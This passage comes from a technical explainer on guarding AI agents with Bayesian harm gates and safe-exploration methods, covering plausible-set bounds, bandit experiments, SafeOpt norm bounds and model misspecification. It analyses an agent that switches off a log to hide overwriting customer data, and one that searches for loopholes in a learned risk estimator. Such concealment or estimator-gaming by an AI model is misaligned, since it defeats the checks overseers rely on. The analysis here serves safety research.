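The proof uses only the fact that the set contains every hypothesis with a weight of α or more. A gate could keep only those hypotheses and have the same guarantee with a set that is no larger. But that set can be empty, for instance at the start, when many hypotheses have equal weight and α is greater than that weight.

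### Five hypotheses

Suppose a gate began with ten hypotheses at a prior weight of 0.1 each, and the data have since ruled out five. The agent proposes an action, and the remaining five look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Weight × harm | Weight ÷ running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.29 |
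| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.030 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 | 0.01 |

The average probability of harm is the sum of the fourth column, 0.052. The rule for independent data selects hypothesis 3, which has the largest product, and gives 0.30. The cautious bound depends on α. At α = 0.2, only the first two hypotheses qualify, so the bound is 0.02, below the average. At α = 0.05, hypothesis 3 also qualifies and the bound is 0.30. At α = 0.004, all five qualify and the bound is 0.90.

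Only the last of these has the guarantee at δ = 0.05, which requires α to be below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. Setting α = 0.05 gives a guarantee that may fail slightly more than half the time, and α = 0.2 gives none. With a high α, a gate that takes the highest estimate in a set can therefore be more permissive than one that averages.

The weak bound is 0.030/0.005 = 6, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. Hypothesis 1 alone, with its 1% risk, would make the bound 1.2.

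With C at 0.1, the averaging gate allows this action and the guaranteed gate refuses it. The guaranteed gate would still refuse it with C at 0.5, but then only because of hypothesis 5, which has a weight of 1%. If that hypothesis is true, the refusal prevents a harm that was 90% likely.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules in a bandit problem small enough for exact calculation. An agent repeatedly picks one of 10 "arms" and receives a random reward. Each arm has a label of ten random bits that the agent can see, and a hidden vector of ten bits determines the rewards. An arm's reward is the number of positions where both its label and the hidden vector have a 1, plus normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden vectors is a hypothesis, and all have the same prior weight.

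In this game, harm means a reward above a limit E, which makes the bandit explode and ends the episode. The team set E to the average reward one would expect from the best arm, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous. This imitates a case where what the user wants to maximise, such as profit, conflicts with safety. An episode also ends after 25 steps or if the gate refuses all ten arms. The agent prefers arms with a high expected reward but chooses with some randomness.

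The team compared four gates over 10,000 episodes:

- a "cheating" gate that knows the hidden vector and so uses the true probability of harm;
- an averaging gate;
- the gate for independent data, which uses the hypothesis with the largest product (the observations here are not independent, because the agent's choices depend on earlier rewards);
- the plausible-set gate, at a range of values of α.

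The cheating gate had almost no deaths when the refusal threshold C was small enough, but many when C was 0.1. Those deaths occurred because C limits only the risk of each action, and the risk accumulates over a long run of allowed actions, not because the gate's estimates were at fault. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 steps is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

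With averaging, the agent also never died at small C, but at larger C it died often and generally earned less than under the cheating gate.

The plausible-set gate's behavior depended mostly on α. With α close to 1, it seldom refused anything, and deaths were frequent. The extra risk increased reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 and high α, reward began to fall because so many episodes ended early. With α close to 0, the gate refused almost everything, so both deaths and reward were low, even when C was fairly large. The gate for independent data was about as conservative as the plausible-set gate at low α. At intermediate α, the plausible-set gate performed much like averaging, sometimes with less reward and more deaths, and sometimes with more reward and fewer deaths.

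At the values of α where the cautious gate was useful, it had no clear advantage over a simple average, which is discouraging for the theory.

A second test measured how often the bound held. The agent chose arms uniformly at random for another 10,000 episodes, with no refusals and no deaths, and the team compared the highest estimate in the plausible set with the true probability of harm. The theorem implies that this estimate is at least as high as the true probability at least 1 − 1,024α of the time, which guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001. At larger α, the bound still held far more often than the theorem guarantees.

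The good overall frequency came from the less dangerous actions. Among actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the estimate was usually too low at large α. A gate of this kind could therefore overestimate harm most of the time and still allow many of the actions it is meant to stop.

### How low α has to be

With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, the true hypothesis has a prior weight of about 0.001. At δ = 0.05, the guarantee therefore requires α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005.

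The effect is easiest to see before the first reward, when all the weights are equal and the nth hypothesis in the ranking therefore has 1/n of the running total. With α = 0.1, the plausible set has ten members, chosen by an arbitrary tie-breaking rule, which helps explain why such a gate underestimates danger. With α below 0.00005, the set includes all 1,024 hypotheses, including the vector of all 1s, under which each arm has the highest average reward that its label permits.

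Averaged over random arms and hidden vectors, E is about 4.1. With that value and C = 0.1, the guaranteed gate would start by allowing only arms with at most two 1s in their labels. About 57% of episodes have no such arm, so the gate would refuse everything and the episode would end before the agent had received any reward or learned anything. SafeOpt avoids this problem because people give it a safe action to start from, which the Bayesian gate doesn't require.

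A very low α is less of a problem when a refusal produces information. In a toy example by Cohen and colleagues, an imitator gradually takes over from a travel agency employee who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. There are 531,441 possible accounts of how she chooses, and α is 10⁻¹⁴. The imitator makes each possible choice with the lowest probability that any plausible account gives it. When these accounts disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks her to choose.

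Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client ever left. About three-eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, so it asked on about 4% of those. Each answer also made the plausible set smaller. In the bandit game, a complete refusal ends the episode and gives the gate no new information.

The example is favorable because the true account is on the list and the imitator can ask at any time. Cohen and colleagues prove that questions become rarer over time, but their bound on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking grows with 1/α³. In this example the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, while the sum cannot exceed 32,768 in a run of that length, so the theory does not explain how good the result was. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate and do not know whether a better bound exists.

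It can also help to collect some observations first and use the resulting posterior as the new prior, as Cohen and colleagues suggest. If each of seven observations rules out half of the remaining hypotheses, 1,024 hypotheses shrink to eight. The truth then has a weight of 0.125, and α only has to be below about 0.006. But the gate gives no protection while these data are being collected, so they have to come from a safe source, such as watching a person do the work. The method also fails if most hypotheses agree about the early observations and differ only later.

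Choosing α also requires knowing the prior weight of the true hypothesis. This is simple if all the hypotheses have equal weight. If the weights differ, the safe choice is to base α on the smallest weight the true hypothesis might have, but an infinite list has no smallest weight. Cohen and colleagues say they can offer no general guidance on estimating the true hypothesis's weight.

### Learning from a mentor

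Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as their first open problem. Even with unlimited data, some simple hypotheses may fit everything seen so far and still imply that harmless actions are harmful. One remedy they suggest is to have a person or a trusted program act as a mentor by demonstrating harmless behaviour.

The idea comes from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020). Their agent takes the most probable hypotheses until they cover a fixed share of the posterior, say 95%, and chooses the plan whose worst case under those hypotheses is best. The agent may hand the decision to a mentor whenever the mentor seems likely to do much better than this worst case. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, while the probability of handing over tends to zero. Like Doob's theorem, this result is asymptotic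 and gives no rate of convergence. The method is also intractable for the general hypothesis classes they consider.

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) obtain a rate with a simpler design. All real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a very large loss. Once the agent has learned to expect good rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. It hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls below a fixed level. It also hands over control at random, with a probability that falls to 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the share of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than the best mentor tends to zero.

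They also prove that the agent, when acting by itself, will not cause certain kinds of simple, recognisable event unless a mentor has already caused an event of the same kind. This result doesn't require a definition of harm, but it depends on the mentors being safe and still requires the true environment to have positive prior weight.

### Computing the posterior

The bandit's 1,024 hypotheses are few enough for a computer to update one by one. Each extra bit doubles the number, so a hidden vector of 100 bits would give about 10³⁰ hypotheses. A hypothesis about a coding agent would have to cover file systems, colleagues and the user's wishes, and even writing one down in full may be impossible.

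Bengio and colleagues propose amortised inference, training a neural network to estimate the posterior. The heavy computation happens during training, so the network can produce estimates quickly at runtime. Bengio argues that these estimates can approach the true posterior as computing power grows, even with limited data. That would suit the bound for dependent observations, which requires an exact posterior but holds with any amount of data.

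Language models have become better at this kind of calculation. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested them in ProteinWorld, a set of invented worlds where a model has to identify a fictional protein from experimental results. They compared each model's stated probabilities with the correct posterior. Models that answered without reasoning generally broke Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models computed the posterior exactly in the easier worlds and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could run code, they came close to the correct answer even in worlds where no exact formula exists.

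This is progress on the arithmetic, but ProteinWorld has a short, explicit list of hypotheses, and its designers specify how probable each experimental result is under each one. Nobody has such a list for the ways deleting a file could go wrong. In the same study, a version of Twenty Questions allowed any animal as the answer, so the researchers had to work with a changing subset of hypotheses, which departs from strict Bayesian updating.

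### Finding the cautious hypothesis

A good approximation of the posterior isn't enough to compute the bound. For each proposed action, the gate also has to find the member of the plausible set that assigns the highest probability of harm, and Bengio and colleagues consider the plausible set much harder to approximate than the posterior.

A common way to approximate a posterior is to draw hypotheses at random in proportion to their weights. This works well for an average, because a rare hypothesis usually contributes little to it. If the draws miss hypothesis 5 in the earlier example, the average falls only from 0.052 to about 0.043, but the maximum falls from 0.90 to 0.30. To have a 95% chance of drawing a hypothesis with a weight of 0.01 at least once, the gate needs about 300 draws. For a weight of 0.00005, it needs to make about 60,000 draws while the agent waits.

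Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for the highest-scoring hypotheses with samplers that start broadly and then concentrate on them. They also hope for bounds that work with partial hypotheses, much as a person weighing a risky decision imagines a few specific ways it could go wrong without constructing a full theory of the world. Their paper contains no such bound. The guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* doesn't use this search because it applies its threshold to the risk under the whole posterior, but its safety claim is therefore relative to that posterior and not to the unknown truth.

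Approximation also weakens the guarantee in a way that the proofs don't cover. If the estimated weight of the truth could be too low by a factor of ten, α has to be ten times lower, which admits still more hypotheses. If the estimates of harm could be too low by 0.05, the gate has to subtract 0.05 from C. Both corrections require a known limit on the error, and nobody has one for a neural network that holds for every input. Bengio and colleagues warn that the agent might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimator. The agent would gain nothing by searching for them if the posterior were exact, but with a learned posterior the search may find precisely the actions whose risk the estimator gets wrong.

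## When the hypotheses leave out the truth or the data cannot pick it out

The guarantees for safe exploration and for Bayesian gates both assume that the truth is among the candidates. A Bayesian gate's candidates are the hypotheses on its list, and SafeOpt's are the functions whose norm is at most B, the number that sets the width of its confidence intervals. If the real safety function has a norm larger than B, SafeOpt's safety proof no longer applies.

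### A bound that practice rarely supplies

The norm measures how sharply a function bends, relative to the kernel, so a function's height is not enough to determine its norm. A function built from kernel-shaped bumps, f(x) = Σ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ), has the squared norm Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ), so a single bump of height 1.4 has a norm of 1.4. Suppose instead that a function has two bumps close together, with coefficients 5 and −5, and that the kernel value between their centres is 0.9. The bumps nearly cancel, so this function also rises no higher than about 1.4, but its squared norm is 25 + 25 − 2 × 25 × 0.9 = 5, which makes its norm about 2.2.

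Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, reviewed the known formulas for the norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into an upper bound B. Formulas that use sampled values of the function generally give lower bounds, while safety requires an upper bound, and they need exact values where the algorithm has only noisy ones. Users can't find B by trial and error because the safety limit applies from the first trial. As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants replaced the theoretical interval width with a rule of thumb, typically 2, 3 or 4 standard deviations (3 in GoSafe).

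To measure the loss from this, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and ran each algorithm 10,000 times per function, with 20 trials per run. The last column gives the value of the action the algorithm ended up preferring, as a share of the greatest possible gain above the safety limit.

| Method | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
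|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, width fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

With δ = 0.01, the theorem guarantees that at most 1% of runs are unsafe for every function. With B = 2.5, the average across functions was 0.9%, but on the worst function 1,338 of the 10,000 runs were unsafe. A user has only one function and can't tell beforehand whether it is a bad one. Guessing a high bound isn't a good solution either, because even the correct bound kept 30% of runs from starting, and a bound twice as large kept more than two-thirds from starting.

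The wrong kernel can also lead to unsafe runs. When Fiedler and colleagues supplied the correct norm but a length scale four times too long, 943 of 10,000 runs on the worst function were unsafe.

The assumed limit on the slope, L, can be wrong in the same way. In the earlier example, SafeOpt used an L of 2 and certified every action within 0.5 of x, where the lower bound was 1.2. If the true L is 4, the value 0.5 away from x can be as low as 1.2 − 4 × 0.5 = −0.8, which is 1 below the safety limit of 0.2.

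The norm and the slope are related. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) uses the inequality

|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ ‖f‖ √(2k(x, x) − 2k(x, x')),

where ‖f‖ is the norm. A norm bound that is four times too low therefore also understates by a factor of four how much f could change between two actions.

### What can replace the norm bound

LoSBO, the last row of the table, is Fiedler and colleagues' own remedy. It drops the norm from the safety rule and assumes a known slope limit L and a known limit E on the size of the measurement error. If a trial at x gave the measurement y, then f(x) is at least y − E, and LoSBO certifies x' if

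y − E − L·d(x, x') ≥ h.

If both limits are correct, every certified action is certain to be safe, so this guarantee has no δ. The Gaussian process only helps choose which certified action to try next, so a bad kernel can waste trials but can't cause harm. However, there is no proof that LoSBO will eventually explore everything within reach, although it did well in the experiments.

Those experiments gave LoSBO a slope limit computed from the true function, with 10% added, which no real user could do. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2024), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest getting the limit from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. An engineer can at least think about whether, for example, one extra turn of a valve could raise the temperature by more than three degrees. But if the limit is wrong, LoSBO fails just as SafeOpt does in the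 example with L = 2.

Another approach is to estimate the norm from the measurements. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, generate random functions that fit the measurements so far, average their norms and add a margin for sampling error. With high probability, the result is an upper bound on the true function's norm, provided that the average norm of such random functions is at least that of the true function. They prove this bound but not the safety of the algorithm that uses it.

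Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, also prove safety. They generate 1,000 random functions, discard up to just under 80 with the largest norms, and use the largest remaining norm as their estimate. With their settings, the probability that every trial is safe is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89, with 99% confidence. The estimate was too low for two of 200 artificial functions in a test. The method also tuned a real pendulum over 30 trials, all of them safe.

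The theorem assumes that the true norm and the random functions' norms are draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to the true distribution, so the random functions in effect serve as a prior. The 200 test functions were themselves random functions of a similar kind, so the test was favourable. The measurements also come from the safe region, while the function may be roughest outside it. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system that multiplies its state by a constant at every step. The state shrinks towards zero if the constant is 0.9999 but grows without limit if it is 1.0001, and smooth measurements on the safe side may give no warning of this change.

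Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, assume nothing about the safety function, but they accept that a chosen share of trials will be unsafe. Their algorithm corrects its intervals after each trial by updating a score:

new score = old score + η(e − a)

Here e is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 if it was safe, η is a step size and a is an internal target. A higher score means wider intervals and fewer certified actions. When the score reaches 1, the intervals become infinitely wide and only the actions already known to be safe remain. The next trial is safe and the score falls, so it cannot exceed 1 + η(1 − a).

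If the score starts at zero, then after T trials it equals η times the number of unsafe trials minus aT. The share of unsafe trials is therefore at most

a + (1 + η(1 − a))/(ηT).

For 50 trials with η = 2, setting a to about 0.276 keeps the share of unsafe trials at or below 0.3. In simulations with a kernel length scale three times too long, SafeOpt's share was above 0.3 for a considerable part of the run, while the corrected algorithm's share stayed below 0.3 throughout.

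A limit of 0.3 permits 15 unsafe trials out of 50. The algorithm also has to learn after each trial whether it was unsafe, and it needs a safe action to fall back on. These conditions are reasonable for film recommendations, one of Zhang and colleagues' test cases, but not for deleting databases. The limit applies to the share of trials that are unsafe, not to the miss rate, which is the share of harmful actions that the algorithm allows.

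Recent work has not removed the need for assumptions. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still assumes a known norm bound and notes that nobody can certify any policy as safe without some structural assumption about the unknown system. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) is fairly tolerant of rules of thumb, which it says often invalidate the guarantee but may still produce usefully cautious behaviour. Cautious behaviour without a guarantee may be enough for a robot that can survive a fall.

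### A posterior that settles on the wrong hypothesis

A Bayesian gate needs realizability, meaning that the true hypothesis is among those it considers and has positive prior probability. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, writes that the likelihood in a Bayesian analysis almost never represents exactly how the data arose. For a coding agent, an exact hypothesis would have to describe every file system, colleague and user accurately.

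When the truth is not among the hypotheses, the posterior usually still converges, but to the hypothesis closest to the truth in relative entropy. Relative entropy is the average log-likelihood a hypothesis loses per observation compared with the truth, that is, the average of log(P(z | truth)/P(z | hypothesis)) over observations z that come from the truth. It is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. The losses add up, so the hypothesis with the smallest average loss eventually takes nearly all the posterior weight. Bengio and colleagues note that their convergence result for independent data still holds in this form. But the result no longer protects against harm, because the closest hypothesis overall can be badly wrong about a particular action.

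Suppose that 1% of the observations concern risky actions, which do harm half the time. The other 99% concern an ordinary yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a download finishes within a minute, and the answer is yes half the time. The gate has two hypotheses with equal prior weight:

- M1 is exactly right about the ordinary outcome but gives risky actions a harm probability of 0.01.
- M2 is right about the risky actions but gives the ordinary outcome a probability of 0.6.

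Their average losses per observation are:

M1: 0.01 × [0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99)] = 0.01 × 1.614 ≈ 0.0161

M2: 0.99 × [0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4)] = 0.99 × 0.0204 ≈ 0.0202

M1 therefore gains about 0.0041 nats on M2 per observation. After 2,000 observations, the expected log-odds are 8.1 in favour of M1, or odds of roughly 3,400 to 1. But the standard deviation of the log-odds is about 15.5, so M2 is still ahead in about 30% of runs. After 50,000 observations, M2 is ahead in fewer than 1%.

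At odds of 3,400 to 1 against M2, an averaging gate puts the risk at about 0.01 and allows actions that do harm half the time. The cautious gate blocks them only while M2 stays in the plausible set. More data makes neither gate safer, because M2's weight, already about 0.0003, tends to keep falling, and any fixed plausibility cut-off α eventually excludes it. Even α = 0.00005, which was strict enough for the bandit with 1,024 hypotheses, would exclude M2 after about 2,400 observations if the weight fell at the average rate.

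Jewson explains that the influence of a poor prior fades as data accumulate, at least in models with finitely many parameters, but more data generally does not fix a wrong model. When the model is wrong, the posterior's uncertainty also becomes unreliable, so a range with 95% of the posterior probability may no longer cover the best available parameter in 95% of repetitions. The posterior may also fail to converge to the closest hypothesis. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) gives cases where the averaged prediction ends up far from every model considered.

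Rare harms are especially vulnerable to this problem because Bayes' rule weighs an error by how much it worsens predictions of the data, not by how much damage it does. In the example, the posterior would favor M2 if risky actions made up more than about 1.25% of the observations, so adding more risky cases to the data would fix this particular gate. Refusing risky actions has the opposite effect because the gate then gets data on fewer of their outcomes.

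### Harm that happened and harm that somebody recorded

The gate can also go wrong when the right hypothesis is on the list. Bengio and colleagues consider one hypothesis in which a harm label in the data means that harm occurred, and another in which it means that somebody or something recorded harm. As long as harm is recorded accurately, the two hypotheses make identical predictions, so no amount of data moves the ratio of their weights from its prior value.

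The hypotheses "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" can give different harm probabilities when harm goes unrecorded. Suppose the first has a weight of 0.1 and the second has 0.9, and an agent proposes to switch off a log and then overwrite some customer data. The first hypothesis gives this a harm probability of 0.9. The second gives it 0, because no record would exist. A gate that uses the weighted average gets 0.09 and allows the action if the refusal threshold C is 0.2. The cautious gate uses the maximum, 0.9, and refuses.

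If the action goes ahead, the harm happens but the data show none. That observation has probability 0.1 under "harm occurred" and 1 under "harm was recorded". Bayes' rule cuts the weight of "harm occurred" from 0.1 to about 0.011, and a second concealed harm cuts it to about 0.001. Later periods of accurate recording don't restore the weight, because both hypotheses predict them equally well. Each concealed harm makes the gate more likely to allow the next one.

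A small enough α stops the gate from allowing the first failure. Until the record fails, both hypotheses describe the data correctly, so the lower bound on the truth's weight also applies to "harm occurred". With δ = 0.05, an α below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 keeps both in the plausible set. The gate can then block the agent from tampering with the record, provided that the "harm occurred" hypothesis treats the tampering, or what it conceals, as harmful. Caution has this advantage over averaging even if the data never distinguish the two hypotheses. However, the protection may end with the first failure. With α at 0.004, two concealed harms are enough to remove the correct hypothesis from the set.

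*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* proposes to separate claims from facts before training. A log entry reporting no errors would enter the data as "the log reported no errors", and the predictor would still have to infer whether there were errors. This stops the gate from treating every record as the truth, but it doesn't supply evidence about what really happened. The paper sets out what the relabelling must achieve but doesn't give a finished algorithm. Its safety claim doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes due to missing data.

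### Possible repairs

The obvious fix is to add more hypotheses. If someone adds a hypothesis M3 that is right about both kinds of observation, the log of its weight relative to M1's rises by an average of 0.0161 nats per observation. Even if M3 starts with a thousandth of M1's prior weight, it reaches equal weight after about 430 observations on average.

The cautious bound can hold even if the list of hypotheses does not contain the truth. When harm itself is not among the observations, it is enough that some hypothesis on the list predicts the observations exactly as the truth does and never gives an action a lower probability of harm than the truth does. That hypothesis's weight has the same lower bound as the truth's would, and its estimate of harm is at least as high. Overestimating harm is therefore acceptable where the data cannot settle how likely it is, although it leads to more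 refusals.

But nobody can tell when a list is long enough. Jewson warns that even some very complex models may be misspecified. In safe exploration, Berkenkamp and colleagues designed an algorithm that keeps enlarging its class of functions until the class contains the true one. Tokmak and colleagues object that the algorithm has no safety guarantee and that nobody knows when the class will include the truth. A longer list also spreads the prior weight more thinly, so α has to fall and the gate refuses more actions. Lengthening the list doesn't help when the record can fail, because the right hypothesis is already on the list.

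#### Slower or redirected learning

Tempering raises each likelihood to a power w between 0 and 1, which makes the posterior less confident. *Diagnosing model misspecification and performing generalized Bayes' updates via probabilistic classifiers* (2019) describes it as a guard against converging too confidently to a poor model. With w = 0.1, the expected log-odds for M1 after 2,000 observations are 0.81 instead of 8.1, so the odds are about 2 to 1. M2 keeps substantial weight, so a cautious gate still refuses risky actions.

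After 20,000 observations, though, the odds are back at 3,400 to 1. With tempering, the gate needs ten times as much data to reach the same wrong conclusion. Making w inversely proportional to the amount of data would hold the odds steady, but then the gate would never rule out a false alarm either. *Synthetic likelihood in misspecified models* (2021) proves that, for a different, simulation-based kind of inference, tempering fails to fix the posterior's odd behaviour under misspecification.

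If the truth is on the list, tempering preserves the lower bound on its weight. The argument for that bound needs the average ratio of a rival's likelihood to the truth's to be at most 1, and raising the ratio to a power below 1 can't raise its average above 1. A gate that tempers therefore keeps the original guarantee, but it refuses harmless actions for longer because it learns more slowly.

A Gibbs posterior, which Jewson also reviews, changes what the gate learns by replacing the negative log-likelihood with any chosen loss. Each hypothesis's weight is then proportional to its prior weight times exp(−loss). If the loss counts each observation of a risky action ten times, M1's loss is 0.161 per observation and M2's is still 0.0202, so the posterior now favors M2 by a wide margin. Counting risky observations 1.3 times would be enough to favor M2.

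This addresses the cause of the failure, but it requires someone to know which actions are risky before the gate has learned it. The scale of the loss is also arbitrary. Doubling it doesn't change which hypothesis scores best but makes the posterior more confident, so someone has to calibrate it. With a general loss, the proof that the true hypothesis keeps a minimum weight also no longer applies.

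#### Hypotheses about part of the world

The partial hypotheses that Bengio and colleagues hope to use might also avoid needing one hypothesis that gets everything right. This is attractive in the case of M1 and M2, because M1 wins by predicting an ordinary outcome that has nothing to do with harm. Suppose the gate instead compares two partial hypotheses, "risky actions do harm 1% of the time" and "they do harm half the time", using only the observations of risky actions, which are about 20 of the 2,000. These observations favour the correct hypothesis by 20 × 1.614 ≈ 32 nats on average, or odds of around 10¹⁴ to 1.

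The difficulty is now how to divide up the world. If the gate puts overwriting a backup in the same category as thousands of harmless file edits, the category's low harm rate will understate the risk of overwriting the backup. Partial hypotheses can also conflict, or miss a harm that arises from two parts together. They are probably the most promising of the repairs, but how to use them with a guarantee is still an open problem.

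#### A reserve for "none of these"

A gate could also reserve some prior weight for the possibility that every listed hypothesis is wrong. Updating that weight requires a probability for each observation under "none of these", and if those probabilities are vague, the weight shifts quickly to a listed hypothesis that is wrong but closer to the truth. Suppose a command succeeds 90% of the time, a listed hypothesis puts the rate at 80%, and "none of these" puts it at 50%. The log odds then move toward the listed hypothesis by about 0.33 nats per observation on average, which multiplies the odds by roughly 750 after 20 observations.

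The gate could instead keep the reserve fixed at, say, 5% and assume that harm is certain if none of the hypotheses is right. In an averaging gate, this raises M1's estimate for a risky action from 0.01 to about 0.06, which is still below a threshold of C = 0.2. It also raises the estimates for other actions, which has the same effect as lowering C to about 0.16. In a cautious gate, the reserve enters the plausible set whenever α is below 0.05. The maximum probability of harm in that set is then 1 for every action, so the gate refuses them all.

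A reserve is useful only if it grows when the listed hypotheses fit badly, so the gate needs a separate check that compares the data with its leading hypothesis's predictions. In the example, M1 predicts 0.2 harms among 20 risky actions, but about 10 occur. Checking the risky actions alone would reveal the problem early, because the chance of two or more harms in the first four risky actions is about 0.0006 if M1 is right. Checking the total number of "yes" outcomes and harms would not reveal it, because M1 predicts about 990 out of 2,000 and the true average is 1,000, a difference well within the normal variation of about 22.

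This kind of check can't raise an alarm until some harm has occurred, so it can't prevent the first irreversible harm. It also relies on the same record as the gate. If an agent successfully conceals harm, the hypothesis "harm was recorded" fits the data perfectly and the check finds nothing wrong. Detecting the concealment requires evidence the agent can't alter, such as a copy of the files on a separate machine or a report from someone who checked what was actually deleted.

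## Which assumptions survive the move to language-model agents

The guarantees described so far were proved for problems with a few settings to tune or a short list of hypotheses. A language-model agent that runs commands, sends email or moves money chooses among far more actions, many of which nobody has taken in quite the same situation. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) notes that using a language model for control gives up the formal guarantees of classical methods. But some of the assumptions behind those guarantees carry over to language-model agents better than others.

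| Assumption | Needed by | What it does in the proof | Does it hold for an agent with tools? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safe first action | SafeOpt | Gives the safe set something to grow from | Mostly: the agent can do nothing, or only read |
| Smoothness | SafeOpt | Extends a certificate to untried actions | Not for the text of commands; perhaps for amounts |
| A measurement after each action | SafeOpt | Narrows the intervals and shows the margin left | Rarely |
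| Repeated trials | SafeOpt | Averages out noise | Only in a sandbox, or by grouping similar actions |
| Realizability | Bayesian bound | Keeps the truth in the plausible set | Nobody can check |
| New proposals resemble past ones | Calibrated thresholds | Makes past error rates apply to new actions | Not if the agent selects what gets through |

### Doing nothing as a safe start

A refusal is a close substitute for SafeOpt's initial safe action. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, models it as an action with no external effect, so it can't break a rule that only forbids things, such as "never email personal data to an unapproved address". Rules that require an action are harder to enforce, such as Ray's example that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. If a gate allows the payment, it can't reverse it when no confirmation comes, but if it refuses, it may block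 an acceptable sequence.

The proof in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) assumes that a harmless baseline action exists in every state, but agents can reach states where none exists. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car heading for an obstacle at high speed, where refusing to steer causes the accident. Similarly, if an agent has taken a service offline for an upgrade and the gate refuses its next command, customers remain without the service.

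Read-only tools are also fairly safe, although reading a file of passwords into the wrong conversation can do damage. They provide information, such as which files a deletion would affect, whereas doing nothing provides almost none. SafeOpt learns about an untried action by measuring similar ones, and no command is similar to doing nothing, so a safe set that started with only doing nothing would never grow.

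### Distance between actions

The command `rm -r ./data` deletes a folder inside the current directory. Without the dot, it deletes a folder at the top level of the machine, which might hold everybody's data. Suppose acceptable actions have a safety value of 1, harmful ones have −1, and the limit is 0. If distance is the number of characters changed, these two commands are 1 apart and their values differ by 2, so the slope limit L must be at least 2. Even if L is exactly 2, SafeOpt can certify only actions within (1 − 0)/2 = 0.5 of a safe command, and every other command is at least 1 away, so it certifies nothing new. With a correct L, the certified radius never extends past the nearest harmful action, so a distance measure is useful only if it puts harmful actions far from acceptable ones.

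The distance also has to depend on the situation. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) contains 24 agent scenarios in which one new fact about the world reverses which action is safe. The text of the action can stay the same, so a distance between action texts can't separate the two cases.

A better candidate is distance between effects, measured by things like the number of files changed, the number of outside recipients or the money spent. Pandya and colleagues use such a measure in a simulated shop, where the safety margin is the user's budget minus the total in the cart. Each extra dollar spent reduces the margin by one dollar, so L is known to be 1. This is about as close as a software agent gets to SafeOpt's assumptions. But the measure covers only overspending. Sending the same amount to a different recipient can turn a routine payment into a theft, and deleting one file can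 be worse than deleting a thousand if that file is the only copy.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) write in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that there is still no suitable measure of distance between the meanings that language models handle.

#### Learned representations

In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) look for a safe set in the language model's internal representations of text, which are long lists of numbers. They learn a set of linear inequalities from examples labelled safe or unsafe, and count a text as safe if its representation satisfies all of them. The safe set is therefore a polytope, a region with flat sides. Unlike the safe set in the Mars rover study, it has no confidence bounds and doesn't grow by exploration.

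The polytope's test accuracy was 84% to 91% on three models. An ordinary neural classifier of equivalent size did better on all three, with 88% to 97%. The polytope's advantage is that its sides tend to correspond to recognisable kinds of harm. In a follow-up, *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), the learned boundary converged to just two planes, which suggests that the geometry may be fairly simple, at least for classifying text.

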